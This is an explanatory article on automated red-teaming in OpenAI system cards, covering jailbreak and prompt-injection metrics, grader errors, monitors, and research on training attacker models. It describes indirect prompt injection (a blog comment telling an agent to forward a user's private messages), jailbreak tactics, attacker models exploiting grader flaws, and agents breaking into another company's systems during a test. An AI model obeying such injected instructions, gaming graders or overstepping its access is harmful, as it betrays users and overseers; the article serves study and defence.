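# Automated red-teaming in OpenAI's system cards, from GPT-4o to GPT-6

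## What a system card reports and how attacks on a model are measured

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to describe its safety tests, their results and the safeguards around the model. OpenAI has published cards for its major models from GPT-4 onwards. Part of the evidence in them comes from red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model or product to find failures before others do. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's earliest red-teaming as primarily manual, but programs and other models now write many of the attacks. To interpret a card's figures, readers need to know who or what attacked, what they attacked, and how OpenAI counted a success.

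OpenAI writes, edits and publishes the cards, which include results from outside testers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, covers disallowed content, accidental destruction of data, resistance to attack, health answers, factual errors and signs that the model acts against its users' wishes. OpenAI collects cards, addenda and updates on a site called *Deployment safety*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company contrasting the cards, which give measurements at launch, with a separate web page where it shares measurements on an ongoing basis.

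OpenAI sometimes updates a system card after launch. It published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026 and added a new set of attack results on 3 August. OpenAI warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with those in the current one, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. When a card compares an old model with a new one, the old model's score may come from a later version of that model than the one OpenAI first released.

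System cards now exist alongside documents that the law requires. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, the company records its risk assessments in a formal model report and publishes details in system cards or other launch documents. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

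### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk. In biology, it could give a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A model with Critical capability creates a new way to cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability.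 If the capability is Critical, it must also have them in place during development.

An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends release, further tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, which it can do without the group. The company's board can reverse that decision. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing and its reasons for deploying with each major release. For models beyond the High threshold, it also commits to publishing some account of the safeguards, redacted where it thinks necessary.

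To learn how dangerous a model would be if it helped with everything, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the released product's safeguards to find out how hard it is to get dangerous help from it. OpenAI lists "automated and expert red-teaming (identifying success per resources)" as one kind of evidence that could support a claim of robustness. Measuring success against resources is sensible because a count of successful attacks means little unless the effort behind them is also reported. OpenAI arranges for outsiders to test the safeguards only if it judges that a release warrants it and good testers are available.

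OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, in cybersecurity. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but that update is late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026, two weeks before Astra's designation, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises a broader approach covering monitoring, alignment and security throughout training.

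### Who or what attacks

Attacks come from OpenAI's staff, outside people and organisations, fixed test sets, and attacker models, which are language models that a developer has prompted or trained to attack another model. As a harmless example, suppose OpenAI had forbidden a model to give anyone a pancake recipe.

An employee who knows how the company trained the refusals might ask for a story in which a grandmother reads her recipe card aloud. An outside tester, such as a pastry chef, would notice that Yorkshire pudding batter is nearly the same as pancake batter and that the rule does not mention it. The chef could also tell whether the quantities in the answer would make pancakes. A fixed test set might hold 300 saved prompts, some of which worked on earlier models, and OpenAI could run all of them on every new version overnight. An attacker model would receive only the goal, generate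 a prompt, receive the refusal and generate another prompt, thousands of times if the budget allowed.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) separates who tests a model from how they test it. Internal and external testers may both work by hand, use automated methods or combine the two, so an external test is not necessarily a manual one. Gray Swan, a company that tested GPT-6 Astra, develops its own automated attack tools.

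Fixed test sets need the same care, because their prompts can come from people or from models. Ahmad and colleagues explain that for the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from human red-teamers as seeds, had GPT-4 generate more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check how the system handled the enlarged set. That set therefore builds on human ideas about what could go wrong. The prompts in the fixed jailbreak test of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came from attacker models, so they reflect whatever those models had learned to do.

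A fixed set of prompts is a static attack because the prompts stay the same whatever the model answers. An adaptive attacker changes the next attempt in response to the model's last answer, such as a refusal. Static tests are easy to repeat and use the same prompts for every model. They become less useful over time because a developer can train a model to handle the known prompts while a slightly different approach still works. OpenAI has retired two older static tests because recent models score near the maximum on them.

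People and automated attackers are also good at finding different things. OpenAI separates issues, examples and attacks. In the pancake case, the issue is that recipes are a problem, an example is a request for buttermilk pancakes, and an attack is the wording that gets the request past a refusal. OpenAI said that people bring diversity to all three and that automation can generate examples and attacks at scale, though automated attackers had often repeated known tricks or produced new ones that failed. Ahmad and colleagues list four purposes for external red-teaming, which are to discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, bring in specialist knowledge and provide an independent assessment. An attacker model with a set goal is clearly suited to stress-testing. It has no obvious way to discover an issue that nobody has thought of, and if it belongs to OpenAI it cannot provide an independent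 assessment, however strong it is.

### The model, the safeguards around it, and the kind of attack

The results of an attack depend as much on the target as on the attacker. A released model is protected by several layers of safeguards, together called a safeguard stack. For the larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes trained refusals, classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes, scans that can block unsafe output in certain conversations, and automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Developers can also restrict or ban accounts.

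The jailbreak evaluations in the robustness chapters of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards attack the model directly, without the production safeguards. This is a reasonable way to test whether the model's refusals hold up, but an attack that succeeds in such a test might fail against ChatGPT, where a classifier could block the answer. These evaluations also don't measure how well the classifiers work. Testing the model with all its safeguards comes closer to what a real attacker faces, but the result applies only to the configuration tested, and OpenAI adjusts its safeguards after launch. When an attack on the full system fails, the tester may also be unable to tell which layer stopped it.

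Cards also distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction intended to override a higher-priority one, and the request itself may be harmless. If a restaurant builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model and instructs it to discuss only reservations, a customer who tricks it into writing a poem has carried out a direct prompt injection. The request overrides the restaurant's instruction, although no safety policy forbids poems.

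Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is usually the victim. For example, a user asks an AI agent (a model that can browse and act through software) to summarise a food blog, and a comment on the blog contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. If the agent complies, the attack has worked, even though the user asked for nothing wrong and may never learn of it. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does little here because forwarding a message is an ordinary task, so the agent has to work out who the instruction came from.

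### Counting successes

The simplest measure is the attack success rate per attempt, which is the share of attempts that succeed. The defender success rate is the share that fail, where the defender is the model under attack, with or without its safeguards. The attack success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts in each of 10 pancake scenarios and gets the recipe 4 times in total, across 3 scenarios. The attack success rate is 4 out of 200, or 2%, per attempt, and 3 out of 10, or 30%, per scenario.

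The third measure fixes an attacker budget of *n* attempts and asks how likely the attacker is to succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 2%, that chance is about 18% for 10 attempts, 33% for 20 and 87% for 100, so a defence that holds 98% of the time fails against most attackers who try a hundred times. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a trick that fails once in a given scenario often fails there again. The formula is therefore useful for understanding how risk accumulates, but unreliable for converting one published figure into another.

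The GPT-6 Astra card uses several of these measures within a few pages. For the fixed jailbreak prompts, OpenAI reports the share that the model refused. For adaptive attackers, it reports what it calls the worst-case defender success rate, which counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. Results for indirect prompt injection are averages per query, and Gray Swan's results are estimated chances of at least one attack succeeding in 1, 10 or 15 attempts. Because these percentages are calculated differently, comparing them directly can exaggerate how much safer the model is against some attacks than others.

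None of them estimates how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Attack tests involve no ordinary users, and when OpenAI draws prompts from real conversations for its content tests, it selects difficult ones.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

Each of these rates depends on a judgement about every answer. Large tests produce more answers than a person could read, so a grader, usually another model, judges them. In the GPT-5.6 jailbreak test, the criterion was whether a response would meaningfully facilitate harm. Automation can therefore be used both to write an attack and to decide whether it succeeded, and attacks written by people may still be graded automatically.

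Grading errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as successful attacks do. If a model never gives harmful help but the grader wrongly marks 1 in 200 harmless answers as harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts is about 39%, assuming the errors are independent. One false alarm is enough for the model to fail by the worst-case measure. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that both the model and the grader have to be robust at a high attacker budget, so it expects results there to vary more and calls them directional rather than definitive. A grader can also pass a harmful answer, which makes the model look safer than it is.

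Training an attacker model on the grader's verdicts rewards whatever the grader accepts as a success, including answers that exploit a flaw in the grading and harm nobody. OpenAI revised the grading in its direct prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.6 partly to make such exploits harder. For indirect injection, success can be checked more reliably, since a program can look up whether the agent sent the message. Human graders don't fully solve the problem for other attacks because, as OpenAI noted in 2024, people need more and more specialist knowledge to judge whether an output is dangerous as models improve. Most people could not judge a laboratory protocol, for example.

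A single working jailbreak, if graded correctly, proves that the model had that weakness. A search that finds nothing shows only that a particular attacker, with a particular budget, failed against one version of the model, as judged by a particular grader. Any broader conclusion is a coverage claim, a statement about how much of the space of possible attacks or harms a test has examined. What can a developer justifiably claim from each kind of red-teaming?

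## GPT-4o and the o-series: human attackers and fixed test sets

GPT-4o accepts text, images, audio and video and can answer in speech, which created risks that OpenAI's written tests did not cover. To find these risks, OpenAI had more than 100 external red-teamers attack the model between early March and late June 2024, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They listed expertise in fields including child safety, law and steganography (hiding messages inside other data).

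The work ran in four phases, each with a more finished model.

| Phase | Red-teamers | What they attacked | Inputs and outputs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Audio and text in, audio and text out | Single-turn |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Audio, images and text in, audio and text out | Single-turn and multi-turn |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Audio, images and text in, audio, images and text out | Multi-turn |
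| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, which they also compared | Audio and video in, audio out | Multi-turn, in real time |

The four groups add up to 170, so some people probably took part more than once. Testers used an internal OpenAI tool in the first three phases and the iOS app, as a customer would, in the fourth. Starting early suits development, because OpenAI could still train away a fault found in March. It is less useful for measuring the safety of the released model, since much of the testing was on versions that no customer used. OpenAI does not report what share of the attacks succeeded.

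### How human findings became automated tests

OpenAI asked the red-teamers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and stress-test the safeguards during development. Their findings prompted OpenAI to build several quantitative tests. For example, red-teamers had examined whether GPT-4o would identify people and whether it would guess at traits a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence or religion. In OpenAI's tests, an early version correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83% of cases, and the released version did so in 98%. On questions about a speaker's traits, the share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%.

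Tests like these check for a problem in roughly the form a person found it, so someone still has to notice new problems.

In some cases OpenAI used the red-teamers' insights for "targeted synthetic data generation", which presumably means having a model write examples that target a known weakness, much as it had done for DALL-E 3. OpenAI does not say which model wrote the examples, or whether they were used for training, testing or both. It also reused some of the red-teamers' material with other voices and examples to see whether the safeguards still worked.

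That is as close as the GPT-4o card comes to automated red-teaming. OpenAI reports no attacker model in the card. It lists Virtue AI among its red-teaming organisations but does not describe what the company did.

OpenAI relied more on automation to prepare and grade the tests. It already had many written safety tests, so it converted the prompts to audio with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, fed the audio to GPT-4o and graded transcripts of the replies. The model's answers were safe 95% of the time in text and 93% of the time in speech. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained in text carried over well to speech.

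OpenAI acknowledges several limits of this method. Equations, code and text that depends on its layout don't convert well to speech, so the company skipped or reworked such prompts. When GPT-4o gives a bad answer, the speech system that read out the question may be at fault. A transcript of the reply also leaves out sound effects or a sudden change of voice. Synthetic speech may not resemble the way people talk to the model. OpenAI tried a range of accents, but says the tests may not capture differences in intonation, background noise or people talking over each other.

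During internal testing and external red-teaming, OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor sound quality and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour. The 93% figure describes clean synthetic speech, so it doesn't cover these conditions. OpenAI listed this among the problems for which its remedies were new or unfinished, and gave no score for it.

### Four sets of known jailbreaks

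In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A system card dated 12 September covers both models (OpenAI, 2024), and a second card followed on 5 December with the full o1 model (OpenAI, 2024). Both cards include the same four jailbreak tests, which OpenAI describes as measuring "robustness to known jailbreaks".

The first test uses production jailbreaks, which OpenAI found in real ChatGPT conversations. The second applies publicly known jailbreaks to requests from OpenAI's standard test of disallowed content. The third uses jailbreaks that human red-teamers wrote. The fourth, StrongReject (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), is an academic benchmark that uses common attacks from the research literature.

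All four sets are static. People wrote the prompts in the production and human-sourced sets, but a program can produce most of the other two by combining jailbreaks with forbidden requests. If a developer has 30 known jailbreaks and 200 forbidden requests, a script can put every jailbreak around every request and produce 6,000 prompts, but those prompts use only 30 methods of attack.

For StrongReject, OpenAI used a stricter measure called goodness@0.1, which scores the model's safety against only the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request. Suppose a tester tries 20 techniques on one request, and the model refuses 18 times and fully complies twice. Its average safety score is 0.9, but its goodness@0.1 is 0, because the two techniques that worked are the most effective 10%. With *K* techniques, the tester averages the lowest *K*/10 safety scores for each request, then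 averages the results over all requests. This roughly matches the position of an attacker who tries every trick on a list and keeps whatever works.

The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Test set | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production jailbreaks | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Known jailbreaks on standard requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
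| StrongReject (goodness@0.1) | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o scores a perfect 1.00 on one set of public jailbreaks and 0.22 on another, and both figures describe its robustness to known jailbreaks. They differ because the sets contain different techniques and requests, and because one score counts every attempt while the other counts only the most successful tenth. "Robustness to known jailbreaks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which jailbreaks are in the set and how the developer averaged the results. OpenAI can still use a test on which every model scores 1.00 to detect whether a later model gets worse, but not to show that one of these models is safer than another.

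OpenAI points out that the reasoning models do clearly better than GPT-4o on StrongReject. It does not discuss the drop from 0.84 for o1-preview to 0.72 for o1. The full o1 model also did slightly worse than the preview on human-sourced jailbreaks.

The December card added fixed tests of direct prompt injection, because developers could now attach their own instructions to o1. OpenAI trained the model to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. In one test, the model played a maths tutor told not to reveal the answer, and the user tried to trick it into doing so. When the instruction was in the system message, GPT-4o withheld the answer in 33% of cases and o1 in 95%. In another test, the system message forbade a certain phrase and a developer message tried to make the model say it. GPT-4o resisted in 82% of cases and o1 in only 70%. These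 tests do not cover indirect injections, which became a bigger concern with browsing agents (Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas).

### New attacks on the same models

External red-teamers had access to o1-preview and o1-mini from early August to mid-September 2024. They wrote most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions of the two models, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts against o1-preview and GPT-4o. In most categories o1-preview did better than both GPT-4o and its own earlier versions. Rerunning the prompts makes the models easy to compare, but attackers can't adapt their prompts to each model's responses.

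OpenAI also worked with outside organisations that used automated jailbreaking in areas including cybercrime, harassment, and dangerous chemical and biological agents. These attacks repeatedly retried requests that the model had originally refused, searching for a way to get a valid answer. OpenAI reports that o1-preview resisted them 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%.

This is the most informative jailbreak result in the o1 cards, although OpenAI gives it only a few lines. Under automated attack, o1-preview was nearly three times as likely to resist as o1-mini. The four fixed sets did not reveal this large difference between two models that OpenAI was about to release together. The models' scores on those sets never differ by more than 0.01, which would suggest that they are equally robust.

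The result is still hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the number of requests, the number of attempts per request or the name of the organisation that ran the attacks. Without knowing how many attempts the attackers had, nobody can tell whether resisting the attacks 44% of the time is good or poor. OpenAI also gives no figure for GPT-4o, so the result does not show whether reasoning made the new models harder to attack in this way. OpenAI concluded that robustness "remains a challenge" and that stronger models can increasingly be made resistant, but the second conclusion rests on a comparison of only two models.

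OpenAI did not repeat the automated test in the December card. It was researching how to train an attacker model around the same time in 2024, but it reported no attacks by its own models in either o1 card. For the full o1 model, it relied on human attackers in two exercises that gave different impressions.

In the first exercise, members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts, talked to GPT-4o and o1 side by side on topics they chose, without knowing which model was which. OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one answer seemed unsafe. The testers rated o1 safer in 60% of these, GPT-4o safer in 28%, and the rest a tie. These figures compare the models only in conversations where something went wrong, so they do not show how often that happened.

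The testers' reasons are as useful as the percentages. Testers who preferred GPT-4o's answer often did so because o1 had given more detail in response to a request for dangerous advice. They also found that o1 went into more depth on risky questions, such as how to attach a rope for rock climbing, while GPT-4o gave generic answers. Sometimes they preferred GPT-4o's refusals because they were longer and more helpful. A fixed test that grades each answer as safe or unsafe would have missed most of these differences.

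The second exercise was a public competition in Gray Swan's online arena, where people tried to jailbreak o1 into producing violent content, self-harm content or malicious code. OpenAI reports the share of submitted attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 6% | about 3.5% |
| Harmful text with an image | 5% | about 4% |
| Malicious code | 5% | about 6% |

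In two of the three categories, o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o, although it had done better on human-sourced jailbreaks, on StrongReject and in the side-by-side comparison. OpenAI's explanation is that attackers could get past both models' refusals, but o1 then wrote longer and more detailed answers. An attempt at violent or self-harm content counted as a success when OpenAI's moderation system scored the answer at least 0.8, and detailed answers were more likely to reach that threshold. This is plausible, but a model that refuses equally often is still more dangerous if it gives better instructions when it fails to refuse.

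The competition also shows why a success rate per attempt needs context. Many contestants may have been beginners, and the average can be low even if a few people succeeded repeatedly. OpenAI does not report how many contestants broke the model at least once.

According to OpenAI's web page for the o1 card, the external red-teamers tested a near-final version of the model, while the fixed safety evaluations used the version released on 5 December. OpenAI judged that the changes between the two versions were too small to affect its frontier testing, since they were mainly to how well o1 followed instructions and formats. That is probably right, though no outside tester checked it.

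### A higher score from an easier measure

OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025. The *o3-mini System Card* rates the model Medium risk for persuasion, weapons and autonomy. It was the first OpenAI model to be rated Medium for autonomy. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safeguards. In the card's introduction, OpenAI (2025) reports that o3-mini matches the best available performance on certain tests of known jailbreaks.

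OpenAI (2025) published the next card, for o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. It keeps only two of the four jailbreak sets, dropping the production jailbreaks and the known jailbreaks on standard requests. OpenAI does not explain why, but most models already scored close to 1.00 on both dropped sets.

| Test set | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
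| StrongReject (share of answers not unsafe) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

On StrongReject, o1 appears to have risen from 0.72 in December to 0.97 in April. The main reason is almost certainly that OpenAI switched from reporting goodness@0.1 to reporting the share of all answers that were not unsafe.

A short calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that o1 scores 0.72 against the most effective tenth of techniques and is perfectly safe against the other nine tenths. Its average over all techniques is then

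0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.972,

which rounds to the 0.97 that OpenAI published. The model need not have improved at all. By the same calculation GPT-4o, with its 0.22, could score as high as 0.92. The calculation is only an illustration, because the two measures may also grade answers differently and OpenAI took its April scores for o1 from the latest version of the model. But it shows that 0.97 on the new measure can hide a serious weakness to the best known attacks.

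The change matters for o3 and o4-mini because the card includes no goodness@0.1 score for them. As OpenAI says, their overall results are on a par with o1's, but it is unknown whether they hold up better against the techniques that worked best on o1.

The fixed prompt-injection tests in the same card also show that a model can resist jailbreaks well and still be vulnerable to direct prompt injection. On StrongReject, a jailbreak test, o4-mini scores within 0.01 of o3 and o1. But when the system message told the models to act as a maths tutor and keep the answer secret, o4-mini kept it secret in only 69% of cases, compared with 91% for o3 and 100% for o1.

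### What a set of known jailbreaks can contain

A jailbreak gets into one of these sets only if somebody has found it and OpenAI has learned of it. The production set contains jailbreaks that the company spotted in ChatGPT, so it lacks any that escaped notice, even if they were more effective. The human-sourced set depends on who the red-teamers were, how long they had and which models they were attacking. The techniques in StrongReject were public before OpenAI released any of the o-series models, so the company had time to train against them. OpenAI does not say in the cards whether it kept any of the four sets out of training.

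Success on known jailbreaks could still carry over to new ones, because OpenAI trains these models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. If a model has only learned to recognise the story about a grandmother who reads her pancake recipe aloud, a user can replace the grandmother with a retired chef and get the recipe. A model that works out that its answer would contain a pancake recipe can refuse both versions. On StrongReject, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview scored 0.84, as we would expect if reasoning helped.

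A model of either kind would pass a test made up of grandmother stories, so telling them apart requires attacks that the developer has not seen, preferably adaptive ones. The automated attacks of September 2024 came closest to this, and they defeated o1-preview more often than not. Reasoning may have made the model much more robust than GPT-4o, but did not protect it from a search aimed at its own refusals.

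OpenAI carefully refers to "known" jailbreaks throughout the jailbreak chapters. In the conclusion of the April card, however, it omits that word and describes the models as "demonstrating resilience against jailbreak attempts", which is a much broader claim. The two fixed sets support the claim about known jailbreaks, but nothing in the card supports the broader one.

### A thousand hours of attacks on the biology safeguards

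People were still the main source of new attacks on o3 and o4-mini. In one exercise, external red-teamers held conversations that included images and compared anonymous answers from GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini side by side. They picked the least safe answer, and OpenAI converted their choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. The testers tended to judge o3 and o4-mini safer than o1, and all three safer than GPT-4o. Like the earlier comparison of o1 and GPT-4o, the exercise ranked the models but did not measure how often each one failed.

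OpenAI also tested whether the models would help create harmful images, using adversarial prompts that people had selected. With all safeguards in place, 98% of results were safe with o3 and 96% with GPT-4o, which the company calls parity. However, o3 complied with only 55% of the harmless requests in the test, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, a difference that an attack test alone would have missed, making o3 look like the better model.

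The most substantial human exercise concerned biology. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI had built a monitor, a separate reasoning model that checks for biological and chemical risks and can block an answer. To test it, OpenAI used 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe during a campaign of about a thousand hours. OpenAI simulated the monitor's decisions and found that it would have missed 4 of these conversations, a recall (the share of unsafe conversations caught) of 98.7%.

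This is the clearest case in these cards of human attacks becoming an automated test. OpenAI also reports how many hours the red-teamers spent, which it doesn't do for the jailbreak sets. The hours work out to about three for each unsafe conversation and about 250 for each one that the monitor would have let through.

But the estimate assumes that attackers do not react to the monitor. OpenAI ran the monitor on saved conversations, so the test does not show what the red-teamers would have done once it blocked them. The company acknowledges that the result "does not simulate adaptive attacks". Repeated attempts alone would also help an attacker. If each unsafe conversation had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, 50 of them would give about an even chance of at least one success. An attacker who worked out what triggered the monitor could do better.

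The set of 309 also contains only conversations that the red-teamers managed to produce and recognised as harmful, so it provides no evidence about approaches they did not think of. OpenAI does not report how often the monitor would block harmless questions from, say, a biology student. Recall does not measure this, since a monitor that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%.

OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below the High threshold in biology, so its framework did not require a formal report on their safeguards. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to an early version of the safeguards, but published no findings from this in the card. It relied on additional human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt after being blocked.

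## OpenAI's 2024 research on training an attacker model

While people were still writing most of the new attacks on the o-series, OpenAI was studying how to train a model to write them. On 21 November 2024, two weeks before the card for the full o1 model, it released two papers. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train an attacker model. The other, by Ahmad and colleagues, explains how the company works with outside red-teamers.

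### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to make attempts like those that scored well. The obvious reward for an attacker model is whether its attack worked, but this doesn't encourage it to find different attacks. If one prompt succeeds 90% of the time and a hundred others succeed 80% of the time, the attacker gets the highest average reward by sending the 90% prompt every time.

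Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, ran into this problem when they trained an attacker to get offensive replies from a chatbot. Before this training, they had a language model write half a million questions, and 3.7% drew a reply that a classifier judged offensive. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Penalising the attacker for drifting away from the model it started as kept the questions more varied, but fewer of them succeeded.

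Other researchers have seen more extreme collapses. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper, Lin and colleagues removed a reward for variety, and their attacker then produced strings such as "would you would would you would you".

A developer who wants to fix a model's weaknesses needs to find many different ones, and a thousand versions of the invisibility question mostly reveal the same one. Asking a model for varied attacks without training it produces variety, but the attacks rarely work because they aren't adapted to the target model. Beutel and colleagues try to make attacks both varied and effective by first collecting varied goals and then training an attacker to achieve them.

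### How a model writes the goals and the rewards

For prompt injection, the researchers show GPT-4 Turbo a couple of example goals, such as getting an assistant to tell the user they have won a car, and ask it for 200 more that are all quite different. For each goal, the model writes an instruction, such as "persuade the user to do daily exercise", and a criterion for success, such as "urges daily exercise". For jailbreaks, the researchers start with prompts that human red-teamers wrote for a dataset published by Anthropic and have a model turn each one into a goal and a criterion.

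The criterion becomes a reward automatically. After the defender answers, a grader model applies a yes-or-no question to the answer, such as whether the text urges daily exercise. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the reward. Beutel and colleagues call this a rule-based reward, and it lets them train on thousands of goals without building a classifier for each.

Indirect prompt injection needs this because no general classifier can recognise a successful attack. For example, a paragraph about the benefits of exercise is a good answer to someone who asked for fitness advice, but it suggests that someone has hijacked the assistant if the user asked for train times.

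### The four parts of the reward

The full reward for an attack multiplies four terms:

R = S × F × D × L

S measures success. For prompt injections, it is the grader's probability of "yes". For jailbreaks, it is

S = 0.5 × P(yes) + 0.5 × M,

where M is the score that OpenAI's moderation model gives the answer for harmful content.

F measures how close the attack stays to an example. Along with each goal, the attacker receives a simple example attack *x*, which usually fails. The researchers convert both *x* and the new attack *p* into vectors, written φ(*x*) and φ(*p*), and compute their cosine similarity, which is higher for texts with similar content:

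F = sim(φ(*x*), φ(*p*)).

The examples differ from goal to goal, so keeping each attack similar to its own example should stop the attacker from using one prompt for every goal.

D rewards variety. The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, and from the second attempt onwards the researchers compare the new attack *p*ₖ with the most similar earlier one:

D = 1 − max sim(*s*(*p*ᵢ), *s*(*p*ₖ)), over all earlier attempts *i* < *k*.

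Here *s*(*p*) is the part of the vector that represents style. To obtain it, the researchers take the example attacks in a training batch, find the space that their vectors span, and subtract the part of φ(*p*) that lies in that space:

*s*(*p*) = φ(*p*) − φ(*p*)P,

where P is the projection onto the space of goals. All attempts at one goal share a topic, so a comparison of the full vectors would partly measure that. Removing the topic should leave differences in wording and tactics.

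L penalises length, falling from 1 for short attacks to 0.5 for long ones. The researchers added it because the attacker could make its attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text. They also think real people are more likely to discover short attacks.

F applies only to the first attempt and D only to later ones. Each term stays constant when it doesn't apply. The researchers rescale F and D, then multiply the terms so that the attacker can't score well by neglecting one of them. If it repeats a perfect attack, S is 1 and D is close to 0, so the product is close to 0, whereas an average of the two would be about a half.

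### One goal through the loop

One of the goals in the paper is to make an assistant answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" when the user wants something else. For example, a user might ask for a pancake recipe, and the assistant looks one up. The attacker receives the goal and the example attack, and writes a sentence asking for the capital. A program inserts the sentence into the search result, the assistant replies to the user, and the grader judges whether the reply names the capital.

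The scores below are invented, with L and any unused term set to 1.

| Attempt | S | F | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | 0.56 |
| Almost the same request again | 0.8 | – | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| New wording that works less well | 0.6 | – | 0.7 | 0.42 |

The attacker gets five attempts per goal during training. After each one, the program reports whether the attempt succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, then requests a different prompt. The new wording receives about five times as much reward as the repetition, although it is a weaker attack.

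The attacker receives its earlier prompts and their scores but not the defender's answers, so it can adapt less than a person who reads a refusal and works out what triggered it. Beutel and colleagues also reward each attempt separately, so the attacker gets no credit for an early probe that makes a later attack possible. They leave that kind of planning to future work.

In the experiment, an attacker trained without the multi-step setup wrote the same request for the Australian capital on its first and tenth attempts. The attacker trained with the full method began with a polite question and ended with a blunter one, followed by "let's flex this A!!". For another goal, it added "i need a spiritual cleanse". The wording changes, but nearly all the printed examples from the full method ask the assistant to put the extra material before its main answer, which a human red-teamer might consider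 a single tactic.

### Results on prompt injection

Beutel and colleagues trained models to attack GPT-4 Turbo. These attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, so that they wouldn't refuse the task. For prompt injection, the attackers trained on 4,664 examples in which they inserted text into web pages. The researchers then tested them on 1,102 examples with new goals, in which the attack appeared in the output of a software function. Each attacker made ten attempts per goal. The figures are averages over the ten attempts, with the spread across three training runs. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

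| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no attack training | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Single-step training with generated rewards | 32% ± 10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Multi-step training | 42% ± 4 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Multi-step training with style reward | 35% ± 3 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Training makes the attacker far more successful and only slightly reduces the overall diversity of its attacks. Even the single-step attacker stays close to the untrained one in overall diversity, which is good evidence that varied goals help preserve it.

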